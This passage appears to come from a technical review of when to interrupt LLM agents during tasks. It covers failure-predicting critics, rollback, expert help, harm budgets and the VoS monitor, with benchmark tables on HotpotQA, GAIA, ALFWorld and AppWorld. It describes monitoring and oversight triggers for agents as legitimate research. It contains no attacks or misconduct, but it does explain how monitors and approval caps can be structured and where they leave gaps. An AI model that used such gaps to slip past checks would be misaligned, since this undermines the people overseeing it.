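Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict from a partial run whether the agent would fail. On new tasks, it scored a random step from a failing run higher than one from a successful run 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.94, where chance is 0.5). They then used it to interrupt three agents whenever its predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, up to three times per task.

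The interventions took two forms. With "rollback", the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. With "append", the software left the action in place and sent the agent a message saying that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. Neither form included an explanation of what was wrong. The researchers tested four versions, running each form with the critic's raw scores and with temperature-scaled scores.

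| Benchmark and agent | Agent alone | With interventions (worst to best version) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
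| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even with the best version, MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA. The other two agents lost much less. Their losses on GAIA may be partly due to chance, because the test had only 30 tasks and could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, where agents fail most often. The evidence for it is weak, because a gain this large would occur 1.4% of the time if the interventions had no real effect, or about 5.6% after correcting for testing four versions.

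An accurate critic can do this much damage because AUROC measures only how well the critic ranks steps, not whether the cut-off is well placed. In one run through 100 HotpotQA tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 58 alone. With the critic switched on, 78 tasks received the maximum of three interventions, so at least 36 of those were tasks the agent had solved alone. A larger critic didn't help either, as versions with 14 billion parameters reached an AUROC of at most 0.927.

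Even if the software had predicted perfectly which runs would fail and used rollback only in those, the three agents would have gained just 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotpotQA.

### More interruptions, larger losses

To separate the effect of frequency from that of timing, Vasudev and colleagues also tried simpler rules with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, all using rollback.

| When the software intervened | Success rate |
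|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| As often as the critic, but without its timing | 49.0% |
| When the critic's score was above 60% | 51.0% |
| When the critic's score was above 70% | 54.0% |
| Only after step five | 53.0% |

The harm from frequent interruptions is clearest with the random rules. Interrupting 20% of steps lowered the score by 8.7 points, and interrupting 50% lowered it by 15.3. The second drop might have been larger without the cap of three interventions per task.

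The critic's timing added only two points over the same number of interventions at a fixed rate. Differences this small are unreliable. With the same 60% cut-off, the critic scored 51.0% here and 54.7% in the main experiment, and cut-offs from 40% to 90% gave scores between 43% and 54% with no clear trend. But none of the rules did better than leaving the agent alone.

The number of interventions also matters less than which agent receives them. With raw scores and rollback, all three agents received between 2.4 and 2.8 interventions per task. On HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 lost no points, Qwen3-8B lost 3.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26.

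Temperature scaling then reduced GLM-4.7's interventions from 2.5 to 0.73 per task. It pulled the critic's scores so far towards 50% that a raw score had to reach about 97% to pass the unchanged cut-off. Yet GLM-4.7's performance didn't improve, as its score went from 70.3% to 68.7%.

### Why early interventions did most of the harm

Vasudev and colleagues traced the losses to tasks that the agent answered correctly within its first two steps when left alone. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and refer to Westerners. Qwen3-8B immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interventions, it returned Chinese characters instead of the English term.

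Another question was which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but ran a search after the first intervention. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

Asking an agent to reconsider a correct answer can't improve the answer, but it can make the agent abandon it. The mix of tasks also changes during a run, because easy tasks finish early and only the harder ones reach a sixth step. Suppose an agent solves 57 of 100 tasks, 45 of them within two steps. At the first step, the average risk of failure is 43%. Of the 55 tasks still running at the third step, 43 will fail, so the average risk is 78%.

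But that doesn't fully explain the results, because the rule that waited until after step five still scored four points below the agent alone, even though it couldn't affect answers given in the first two steps. Either late interventions also did some harm, or the four-point gap is due to chance.

Waiting can also remove the benefit. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 5.8% alone. Under the same rule, it scored 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with the message.

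### Recoveries and disruptions

Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention. With r for the recovery rate and d for the disruption rate (g and h in the earlier cut-off formula), the success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when

p > d / (r + d).

This is the same formula with the cost of interrupting set to zero, applied to a set of tasks instead of a single decision.

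The published HotpotQA scores are enough to calculate r and d for rollback with scaled scores. For Qwen3-8B, perfect prediction would have added 7.7 points, so rollback rescued 7.7 of every 100 tasks. Since the score fell by 2.3 points, rollback must also have broken 10 of every 100. That makes r = 7.7/43, or 17.9%, and d = 10/57, or 17.5%.

| Agent | Failure rate | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate |
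|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 15.8% | 9.0% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11.1% | 46.9% | 81% |

All three agents failed less often than the break-even rate. Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7 were fairly close to it, while MiniMax-M2.1 would have had to fail more than twice as often for rollback to help. (The paper also lists pooled counts of 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1, but these can't describe runs in which its score fell by 26 points or more.)

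By the same formula, intervening less often can't by itself turn a loss into a gain. If the software skips half of its interventions at random, r and d both fall by roughly half, so the loss shrinks but the break-even rate stays the same. To get a gain, the designer has to change which runs receive interventions or what the interventions contain.

### Running a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates before deployment by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without interventions. The designer should switch the interventions on only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin.

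In the pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time without help. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points, which matches the pilot's 4.7 points apart from rounding.

This match is expected because, within a single pilot, pr is the share of tasks recovered and (1 − p)d is the share disrupted. The test therefore only checks whether recoveries outnumber disruptions, which comparing the two success rates would also show.

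The formula is more useful for predicting what happens on tasks with a different failure rate, provided that r and d stay the same, which they didn't here. In the full test of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94.2% of the time, so the pilot's rates predicted a gain of about 8 points. Rollback gained only 1.1 points with scaled scores and 2.1 with raw ones.

One likely reason is the small sample. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task. Interventions disrupted 9 of the 16 runs that succeeded without help and recovered 16 of the 134 that failed. With only 16 successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere between 33% and 77%. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a result at least as favourable as 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions would still occur about 11% of the time.

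A pilot of this size can reliably detect only large effects. If interventions change the outcome of 17% of tasks, as they did here, a pilot has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 16 points with 50 tasks, or about 12 points with 100. Either pilot could detect a collapse like that of MiniMax-M2.1, which would have about 15 disruptions and 2 recoveries in 50 HotpotQA tasks. Detecting a gain of 2.8 points would take about 1,700 tasks.

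A sensible procedure is therefore:

1. Choose 50 to 100 tasks that resemble the agent's real work, and run each one with and without interventions. Keep the model, tools and step limit the same.
2. Run each task a second time without interventions, to see how often outcomes change by chance.
3. Count the recoveries and disruptions. If disruptions clearly outnumber recoveries, redesign the intervention or leave it out. If the numbers are close, run more tasks before deciding.
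4. Repeat the pilot when the agent's model, the type of task or the content of the interventions changes.

The second step matters because an agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time without help. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, always picking the better of two unassisted runs would add 11.0 points, more than the 7.7 points that rollback could add with perfect prediction.

Running a task twice is therefore an alternative to intervening, but it requires a way to pick the better run. In a small test on tasks where only one of two runs succeeded, the critic picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen3-8B.

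### Asking after repeated failures

Interventions can help far more when they contain knowledge the agent lacks. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) describes AHCE, a system that lets an agent in the video game Minecraft ask a human expert for help. A sub-task fails when it exceeds its step limit. Once the number of consecutive failures exceeds a set limit, a language model questions the expert and turns the answers into a plan.

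Ten experienced players each served as the expert for 15 tasks. With three failures allowed, the success rate on hard tasks rose from 10% to 82%. The expert was busy for an average of 79 seconds in a run of about 21 minutes. When the expert received only a log of the agent's actions, the success rate was 68% and the expert was busy for 310 seconds.

Success rose from 10% to 82%, so the experts' help must have rescued at least 80% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, compared with about 12% for the critic in the ALFWorld pilot. The experts knew things the agent didn't, for example that mining stone requires a pickaxe and that the best way to find stone is to dig down. The trigger also fired only after the agent had failed the same sub-task four times in a row, so the help was unlikely to disrupt a run that was going well.

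The researchers varied the number of allowed failures on one hard task, crafting a stone pickaxe. Raising the limit from one to three reduced the human's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the success rate fell sharply and the total time became less predictable, because the agent sometimes solved the problem itself and sometimes got stuck in long loops. On an easier task, crafting a wooden sword, the success rate stayed at 100% with up to five allowed failures.

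Measuring autonomy by the human's share of the time can make an agent look more autonomous than it is. On the hard task, human time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds however many failures the researchers allowed. A minute of help is 10% of a ten-minute run but 5% of a twenty-minute one, even if the agent spent the extra ten minutes stuck.

### Help at the wrong moment

Useful information can also disrupt a run. In *HAS-BENCH*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 397 tasks with users simulated by a language model. On coding and research tasks, they compared three levels of user involvement with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent worked alone at the first level and as an equal partner with the user at the second. At the third, the user also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point in the conversation.

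| Tasks | Agent alone | Equal partners | User volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Volunteering information fixed 27 tasks that failed under equal partnership, but it caused 13 that had succeeded to fail. A language model reviewed these 13 failures and attributed seven to premature interventions, six to redundant or distracting ones, and none to misleading information.

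The agent's failure rate was far above the break-even rate in coding but only just above it in research. In coding, the volunteered information turned 19 of 55 failures into successes and 6 of 60 successes into failures, which gives a break-even failure rate of 22%, compared with an actual rate of 48%. In research, it turned 8 of 10 failures into successes but 7 of 20 successes into failures, so the break-even rate was 30% and the actual rate 33%. If the agent had been slightly better at research, the same information would probably have lowered its score.

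Wu and colleagues also gave the simulated users different personalities, such as a novice, a senior reviewer and an impatient programmer for the coding tasks. Between personalities, the human share of steps differed by only about one percentage point, but the agent's success rate in coding differed by 22 points. In research, which used another set of three personalities, the success rate differed by 33 points.

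Some agents can't use the help they get. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the user contributed 41% of the steps in coding tasks, but the success rate was 1.7% with or without the user.

### Why the results differ

The losses with the critic and the gains with richer guidance can both be real. On GAIA, the critic lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate, while ExpSeek's guidance raised it, even when given as often as the cooldown allowed. The two experiments used different agent software and may have used different GAIA questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the ExpSeek result shows that frequent interventions don't always harm this model.

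The content of the interventions probably explains much of the difference. ExpSeek's guidance contained advice from a larger model, whereas the critic's message contained only a warning that the agent was probably about to fail.

Longer intervention messages don't reliably improve performance. Vasudev and colleagues also had the agent's own model explain what might be wrong. On HotpotQA, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.7% with the standard message to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without intervention. It lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score from 36.7% to 24.7%. Because the explanation comes from the agent's own model, it adds no new knowledge, but it can make an unfounded doubt more persuasive.

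The agents also differed in how much they could do in response to an intervention. With constant guidance, ExpSeek's runs roughly doubled in length. The agents interrupted by the critic had a limit of 15 actions, and some reached it without giving an answer.

### Learning under frequent takeover

The agent's weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments, so the interventions couldn't make it more or less independent. They can during training, because the agent then learns from runs that someone else has partly controlled.

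Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, analyse what happens when a supervisor overrides some of the agent's actions during training. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods, make an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. Suppose the supervisor takes over in situation s with probability g. The probability of action a is then

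π_mix(a|s) = g · π_sup(a|s) + (1 − g) · π_agent(a|s),

where π_sup and π_agent are the probabilities with which the supervisor and the agent would choose it. The lesson from that action has the weight

w = (1 − g) · π_agent(a|s) / π_mix(a|s).

This weight is the probability that the agent, rather than the supervisor, chose the action. If g = 0, the weight is 1 and the agent learns as usual. If g = 1, the weight is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the step, because changing its own preferences wouldn't have changed the action.

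For values in between, the agent still learns something. Suppose g is 0.5, and the agent would choose an action 20% of the time while the supervisor would choose it 80% of the time. The action then has an overall probability of 50%, and its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2. Averaged over all actions, the weight is 1 − g.

A hard trigger that hands over control above a cut-off therefore removes the learning signal where the agent is most uncertain, so the agent may remain unreliable in those situations once the supervisor is gone. A probabilistic trigger keeps part of the signal at every step inside its band, which is an advantage for training, although Ma and colleagues didn't test it. It doesn't help above the band, where the trigger always fires.

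The result applies to takeovers. If the agent receives a hint instead, it still chooses its own action, so the learning signal remains, but it learns to act with the hint present.

One common remedy is to train the agent to imitate the supervisor at overridden steps. Ma and colleagues instead use a training method that can learn from an action's result regardless of who chose it. In one task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Without guidance, the agent learned to stand still because moving used energy. After 3,000 steps in which rules written by a language model adjusted its actions, it learned to rock the car and kept doing so without help.

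The researchers tried guidance periods between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and moderate lengths worked best. Short periods produced too few guided examples, while long ones kept the agent from exploring better solutions of its own.

### Corrections that fade out

In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) correct an agent during training only if all its attempts at a task fail. A copy of the agent's model with access to the grading criteria looks for the decisive mistake and rewrites that step. A further check rejects rewrites that reveal hidden information.

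This rule makes interventions rarer as the agent improves. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, eight independent attempts all fail 66% of the time. That figure falls to 17% when the chance of success is 20%, and to 2% when it is 40%.

The table shows success rates on single attempts after training, when the agents worked without corrections. In the navigation tasks, the agents plan routes with a real map service.

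| Model and tasks | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With corrections during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, navigation | 22.7% | 35.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, 20 hard tasks | 18.8% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 20 hard tasks | 26.3% | 52.5% | 85.0% |

These are gains in independence, because agents trained with corrections did better without help than agents trained without them. The share of navigation tasks solved before any correction also rose during training.

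The corrections had to resemble something the agent might have written itself, so Chen and colleagues discarded any rewritten step whose perplexity under the agent's own model was above 5. Without this filter, Qwen3-8B's navigation score was 50.0% instead of 57.3%. The Qwen3.5-9B agent also learned less from the corrections of a more capable 397-billion-parameter model than from those of its own model.

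Corrections that reveal too much can be worse than no corrections. Without the check for hidden information, the navigation score fell to 26.0%, below the 35.3% from ordinary training.

### Interventions as a training signal

An agent can also learn from the timing of interventions. In *RLIF*, an earlier study on robots, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave a reward of −1 to the action just before each intervention and 0 to every other action. The robot learned to avoid situations in which its supervisor would step in.

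They defined two kinds of simulated supervisor. A random supervisor intervenes with the same probability at every step. A value-based supervisor intervenes with a high probability, such as 95%, when its own action would be better than the robot's by a set margin.

If a random supervisor intervenes at 10% of steps, the average penalty is 0.1 for both good and bad actions, so the robot can't learn from it which actions to avoid. With a value-based supervisor, the average penalty is 0.95 for a clearly bad action and zero for a good one. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that supervisors are more likely to intervene after bad actions, even if they can't perform the task well themselves.

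### Caps, cooldowns and minimum steps

In the test where 78 of 100 tasks reached the cap of three interventions per run, the cap determined the total more than the critic did. A cap alone allows the software to use all its interventions in the first few steps.

A cooldown spreads interventions out. In a run of 15 steps, a four-step cooldown allows at most three interventions, at steps 1, 6 and 11 at the earliest. A one-step cooldown allows up to eight.

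Neither limit protects a correct answer at the start of a run. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend blocking interventions during the first two steps, which they estimate recovers two to three points. A designer can choose the minimum step by looking at unassisted runs. If most successful runs end by step three, interventions can start at step four. But the ALFWorld results show that waiting too long can remove the benefit on harder tasks. AHCE avoids a fixed minimum by counting failures, so it can intervene early when a sub-task goes badly and stay out of a long run that is going well.

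The step limit should also leave the agent time to answer after an intervention. A designer can add a step to the limit for each intervention, or stop sending hints when only a few steps remain. During training, guidance should also end at some point. Ma and colleagues set a step after which all guidance stops, and the agent's performance after that shows what it can do alone.

These limits suit hints but not permission checks. With a cap of three approvals, a fourth dangerous payment would go through unchecked, and a minimum step would let an agent delete files in its first action. If an agent needs approval too often, the software should pause the run until someone can respond, and the designer should consider giving the agent fewer dangerous tools.

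## Finding the steps where an intervention helps

Intervening doesn't always help when an agent is likely to fail or has just made a mistake, because the agent may fail whatever message it gets, or may be about to fix the mistake itself. Several studies from 2026 therefore directly measured the benefit of an intervention by restarting agents from the same point with and without it.

### Failures that help can't prevent

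Suppose two shopping agents each have an 82% risk of failure. The first keeps searching for the wrong product but could still buy the right one if someone pointed out the mistake. The second has already bought the wrong product from a shop that doesn't accept returns. A hard trigger with a 70% cut-off sends a message to both agents, and a rising probability gives both the same chance of getting one, but a message can help only the first agent.

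In the live tests in Zhang and colleagues' *Calibration Is Not Control*, a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0. Each step subtracts 0.01, and handing the task to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. If both agents had ten steps left, a successful handover of the first run would be worth 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85, while letting it fail would be worth −1.10. A handover of the second run would be worth −1.15, so the agent should quit.

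In the household tasks, when the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The handover in this test went to an idealised expert, so a real helper would probably rescue fewer runs.

Other errors need no help. *When to Intervene* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used a desktop computer or the web. The agents fixed 725 of them on their own (55% of the desktop errors and 33% of the web errors). The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. In one run, an agent looking up flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

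Waiting two or three steps after an error would avoid many unnecessary messages, but it would also delay help for the errors the agent can't fix. Duan and colleagues didn't test any interventions, so an intervention might not have fixed some of the remaining errors either.

### Intervening at every step

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li and colleagues tried intervening at every step to find where it helped. Two agents, based on the open-weight models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, first worked through 932 tasks each without help. In AppWorld, they wrote code to operate simulated phone and web apps. In ALFWorld, they did simulated household chores, and in WebShop, they looked for a product matching a description and tried to buy it.

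This produced 1,864 trajectories. The researchers replayed each one up to its first step, inserted a message and let the agent finish the task. They did the same after each later step, up to the last one before the end. They ran the whole procedure with each of four kinds of message: a reflection by the agent's own model, a critic's correction, an action dictated by a stronger model, and advice based on past mistakes.

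The total came to about 82,000 continuations, or 44 per trajectory. That corresponds to four messages at each of 11 steps. The resulting stepwise outcome table lists how much each message at each step changed the final score:

Δ = score with the message − score without it.

A successful run already has the full score, so its entries can only be zero or negative. All four kinds of message lowered the average score when inserted at a random step of a successful AppWorld run, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and up to 0.32 for Qwen. AppWorld tasks either succeed or fail, so a loss of 0.32 means that about a third of Qwen's successful runs failed after the most harmful kind of message. Some of this loss may be due to chance, because a run that succeeded once can fail when it restarts from the same step without any message.

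### Detecting failure and locating a helpful step

Li and colleagues then checked how their 14 uncertainty scores related to these outcomes. A classifier that combined all 14 over a whole AppWorld run detected failing runs with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen, so uncertainty gives some indication of whether a run needs help.

A designer evidently can't choose a signal for timing interventions by how well it detects failure. The researchers ranked the 14 signals twice, first by how well they separated failing runs from successful ones, and then by how well they picked out the helpful steps within a failing run. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen, when it would be close to 1 if these were the same ability. With only 14 signals, neither figure is clearly different from zero, but both are far from 1.

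P(True), the model's estimate that its own output is right, was the most consistent signal for locating steps where an intervention helps. Yet it was among the weakest detectors for Gemma, and for Qwen it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44.

Even P(True) only weakly predicted which steps advice would help most. Li and colleagues ranked the steps of each failing run by P(True) and by how much advice helped, then compared the two rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.15 for both agents, the highest of all 14 signals. Ignoring ties, this means roughly that the more uncertain of two steps was the better moment for advice 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For every signal, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs.

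Finding the agent's mistake doesn't show where to intervene either. In runs that a message could save, the first step a judge labelled wrong usually came in the last third, but messages helped most in the middle. Messages also helped less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right. The agent has probably already gone off course by the time its mistake becomes obvious. These results are a problem for ExpSeek, which sets its bands using labels of right and wrong steps.

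The best moment to intervene also depends on the kind of message. For any two of the four kinds, the rankings of steps within a run had an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.19. The kinds were more alike in which runs they could save at all, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.66. A trigger tuned for one kind of message may therefore be badly timed for another.

### Learning the value of an intervention

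Li and colleagues used the table to train a monitor called VoS, short for "value of steering". At each step, VoS estimates how much a message would change the final score:

V(t) = E[Δ at step t | uncertainty scores].

One version runs live and uses the scores up to the current step to decide whether to intervene immediately. The other waits until the run is over, uses all the scores and can roll the run back to an earlier step before anyone accepts the result. Both insert only advice based on past mistakes, because letting the monitor choose among the four kinds of message brought no overall improvement.

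The monitor's inputs are the step number and all 14 signals, along with measures such as how far each signal is from its average for the run and how much it has just changed. The monitor has two versions. The live one is a linear formula, and the other combines many small decision trees. Because the training data include successful runs, the monitor also learns where advice does harm.

To see how much the measured outcomes contributed, the researchers trained the monitor on the same inputs to predict other things. The table shows success rates for Gemma on AppWorld, where the agent alone scored 69.0%.

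| What the monitor learned to predict | Rollback after the run | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run fails | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Whether a message helps, yes or no | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Whether the step is correct | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| The chance of success without help | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| The measured change in score | 73.4% | 73.6% |

For rollbacks, predicting failure gained almost nothing, while predicting the change in score gained 4.4 points. In live use, the method based on the measured change scored only about a point higher than the alternatives, less than its score typically varied between random splits of the tasks.

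### Setting a harm budget

VoS intervenes if the estimated value reaches a cut-off. Li and colleagues set this cut-off using the false-trigger rate, the share of successful runs that the trigger interrupts. The designer chooses a maximum for this rate, called the harm budget α.

The calculation uses only successful training runs. Models that weren't trained on a run's task estimate the value of a message at every step of that run. As with LEASH, only the highest estimate in each run matters. The cut-off is the (1 − α) quantile of these highest estimates.

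Suppose ten successful runs have the following highest estimates:

0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15.

With a budget of 20%, the trigger may interrupt two of the ten runs, so the cut-off must be between 0.08 and 0.11. The usual quantile formula puts it a fifth of the way up that range, at 0.086. The cut-off rises to 0.114 with a budget of 10%, where the trigger interrupts one run, and falls to 0.066 with a budget of 30%, where it interrupts three.

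Now suppose a new run has estimated values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.04 at its first five steps, and the cut-off is 0.086. A live monitor intervenes at the third step, the first to reach the cut-off. A monitor that waits for the end of the run rolls back to the fourth, which has the highest value. (The two versions of VoS have separate models and cut-offs, so their estimates would differ in practice.)

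Li and colleagues tried budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% on the training runs and kept the one that scored highest. The budget is a target that new runs can exceed. Gemma had only about 89 successful training runs on AppWorld, so the cut-off for a 10% budget depends on the nine or so runs with the highest estimates. The researchers also refit the model on all the training data after setting the cut-off, which shifts the estimates slightly.

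The budget limits the harm to successful runs, which the trigger can't reliably identify. Qwen solved 65.5% of its AppWorld tasks without intervention. If a message causes 32% of these successful runs to fail, interrupting all of them would lower the success rate by 21 points, and interrupting a tenth of them would lower it by about two. When Li and colleagues raised the budget to 100%, the gain shrank in 9 of 12 settings. A simpler rule that sent one message in every run helped Gemma on AppWorld but lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 points.

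A false-trigger rate also counts interruptions that do no harm. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, limit the harm instead. They gave an ALFWorld agent outdated observations or withheld them, and tested a refresh that makes the agent look at its surroundings again. In 106 tasks, refreshing after a correct observation rescued 2 runs and broke 6. Refreshing after an observation two steps old rescued 17 and broke 10.

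Their trigger predicts the chance of success with and without a refresh. They set its cut-offs so that, among training runs with correct observations, refreshes turned at most 2% from successes into failures. In 300 test runs, refreshes rescued 11 runs and broke 2, raising the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. The trigger never fired when the observation was correct. But a simpler trigger that only detected faulty observations and fired about as often reached 72.3%, and the one-point gap may be due to chance.

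### What VoS gained

VoS improved on the unassisted agent in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and version. WebShop results are average scores, and the others are success rates.

| Benchmark and agent | Agent alone | VoS, live | VoS, rollback after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5% | 66.6% | 66.5% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5% | 82.6% | 85.2% |
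| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5% | 71.1% | 78.4% |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7% | 72.6% | 72.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5% | 65.6% | 67.1% |

The average gain over the unassisted agents was 7.8 points, but nearly half of the total gain came from Qwen on ALFWorld, and without ALFWorld the average was 3.8 points. VoS also beat the strongest of five earlier triggers in 11 of the 12 settings, by 2.9 points on average. One of the five was the perplexity cut-off from ReDAct.

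Some of the gain also came from running part of the task again. To measure this, Li and colleagues restarted runs from the same steps without a message and subtracted the resulting change. This reduced Qwen's gain from rollbacks on ALFWorld from 25.9 points to 17.3. In Qwen's live runs on AppWorld, a gain of 1.1 points became a loss of 0.1, so the advice itself did not help there. VoS was still the best of the six triggers in 10 settings.

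Rollbacks gained 8.7 points on average, and live messages gained 6.9. *Last Step Matters* similarly found that confidence-guided retries after a run worked better than interventions during it. It also found that uncertainty during a run was of little use for predicting failure early. But rollbacks are possible only where the software can undo the agent's actions.

Messages after the first added little. In a separate test on AppWorld with Gemma, the researchers allowed up to five per run, and the first alone gave at least 70% of the best gain for every trigger that helped.

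### What the data cost

The stepwise outcome table takes a lot of work because a designer has to build a new one for each agent, type of task and kind of message. A designer who has already chosen one kind of message needs 11 continuations per run instead of 44, and could probably manage with fewer. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on ALFWorld, running only a quarter of the extra continuations, chosen where the model was most uncertain, kept 92% of the gain.

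The tasks must also allow replays. A simulated shop can be reset to an earlier state, but a company can't undo an email to a real customer and try a different one. When a task can't be replayed, randomly giving or withholding hints in live use is a more practical way to collect data, although it shows only one outcome per situation.

VoS also depends on token probabilities, which restricted the tests to open-weight agents of moderate size. A monitor that instead used only the agent's stated confidence gained at most about a third as much as VoS on AppWorld. Gemma stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps.

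The signals themselves can take little compute. For P(True), Gemma reads about 7,600 extra tokens per step if it has to reread the whole run, which is about as many as the step itself uses. If the software caches the earlier text, Gemma reads only 33 extra tokens per step.

### When the same signal has opposite meanings

In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, the reversal between models was largest on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, where the correlation between entropy and the benefit of extra computation was −0.16 with Phi-3.5 and +0.43 with Llama-3.1-8B.

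They explain this with two kinds of uncertain situation. In the first, the agent has several workable options and can find the best by trying them. In the second, the agent lacks information, so trying options only builds on a misleading starting point. Entropy is high in both, so its correlation with benefit depends on how common each kind is. Suppose the correlation is +0.4 in the first kind and −0.4 in the second. In their simplified model, the overall correlation is +0.2 if a quarter of the situations are of the second kind, and −0.2 if three quarters are.

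One experiment supports this explanation only in part. On HotpotQA, giving the agent the relevant evidence in advance raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as the explanation predicts. But restricting the available evidence also raised the correlation, to +0.12, when it should have lowered it.

Their method, DIAL, learns the direction from data for each model and type of task. During a trial phase, it picks steps at random for testing the extra computation, because testing only uncertain steps would build in the assumption that the method is supposed to check. At each chosen step, the software tries both the agent's own action and the one found with extra computation, and records which leads to the better result. DIAL then fits a formula that can give each signal a positive or negative weight, and applies a fixed cut-off to the formula's output.

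Reversing the learned weights lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 percentage points on three of six benchmarks and by about 3 points on the others. In 16 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, DIAL with the correct weights had the highest success rate among seven methods for allocating computation. But in the crafting game Plancraft, it reached 23.3% with Qwen3-4B, while the same agent reached 29.8% without extra computation. Learning the direction of a signal therefore doesn't replace a pilot that checks whether the intervention is worth using.

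VoS differs from DIAL mainly in learning how much a message helps instead of only whether it does. In the VoS experiments, DIAL gained at most one point on AppWorld. However, the version tested used only entropy and the step number, and it sent advice instead of running extra computation, so the result doesn't show how well the original method works.

### What this means for both trigger forms

Both hard and probabilistic triggers can use the estimated value of an intervention instead of entropy, and this may matter more than whether the trigger is hard or probabilistic. Suppose 100 steps have the same entropy, and a message would gain 0.3 of a task at half of them and lose 0.2 at the other half. A trigger based on entropy treats all 100 alike. If it fires with probability p, it gains 15p − 10p = 5p tasks on average, so no cut-off or ramp can gain more than 5. A trigger that could tell the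 two groups apart would fire only where the message helps and gain 15.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such a change by training the score on the results of intervening instead of on failure, keeping the inputs, the learning method and the way of setting the cut-offs the same. The average loss compared with the best choice in hindsight fell from 0.513 to 0.094, again with an idealised expert. In live tests with handovers to GPT-5.4, a controller trained on the results of each option handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, compared with 48% and 37% for a trigger based on the risk of failure.

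A harm budget also works with a probabilistic trigger. In the ten successful runs above, one random draw per run could decide whether to intervene, with a probability based on the run's highest estimate. If that probability rises from 0 at an estimate of 0.05 to 1 at 0.15, the last four runs have chances of 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%. These add up to two expected interruptions among the ten runs, the same 20% as with the cut-off at 0.086. As with entropy, the cut-off rescues more runs for the same budget if the estimates are informative, while the probabilistic trigger provides data for checking them.

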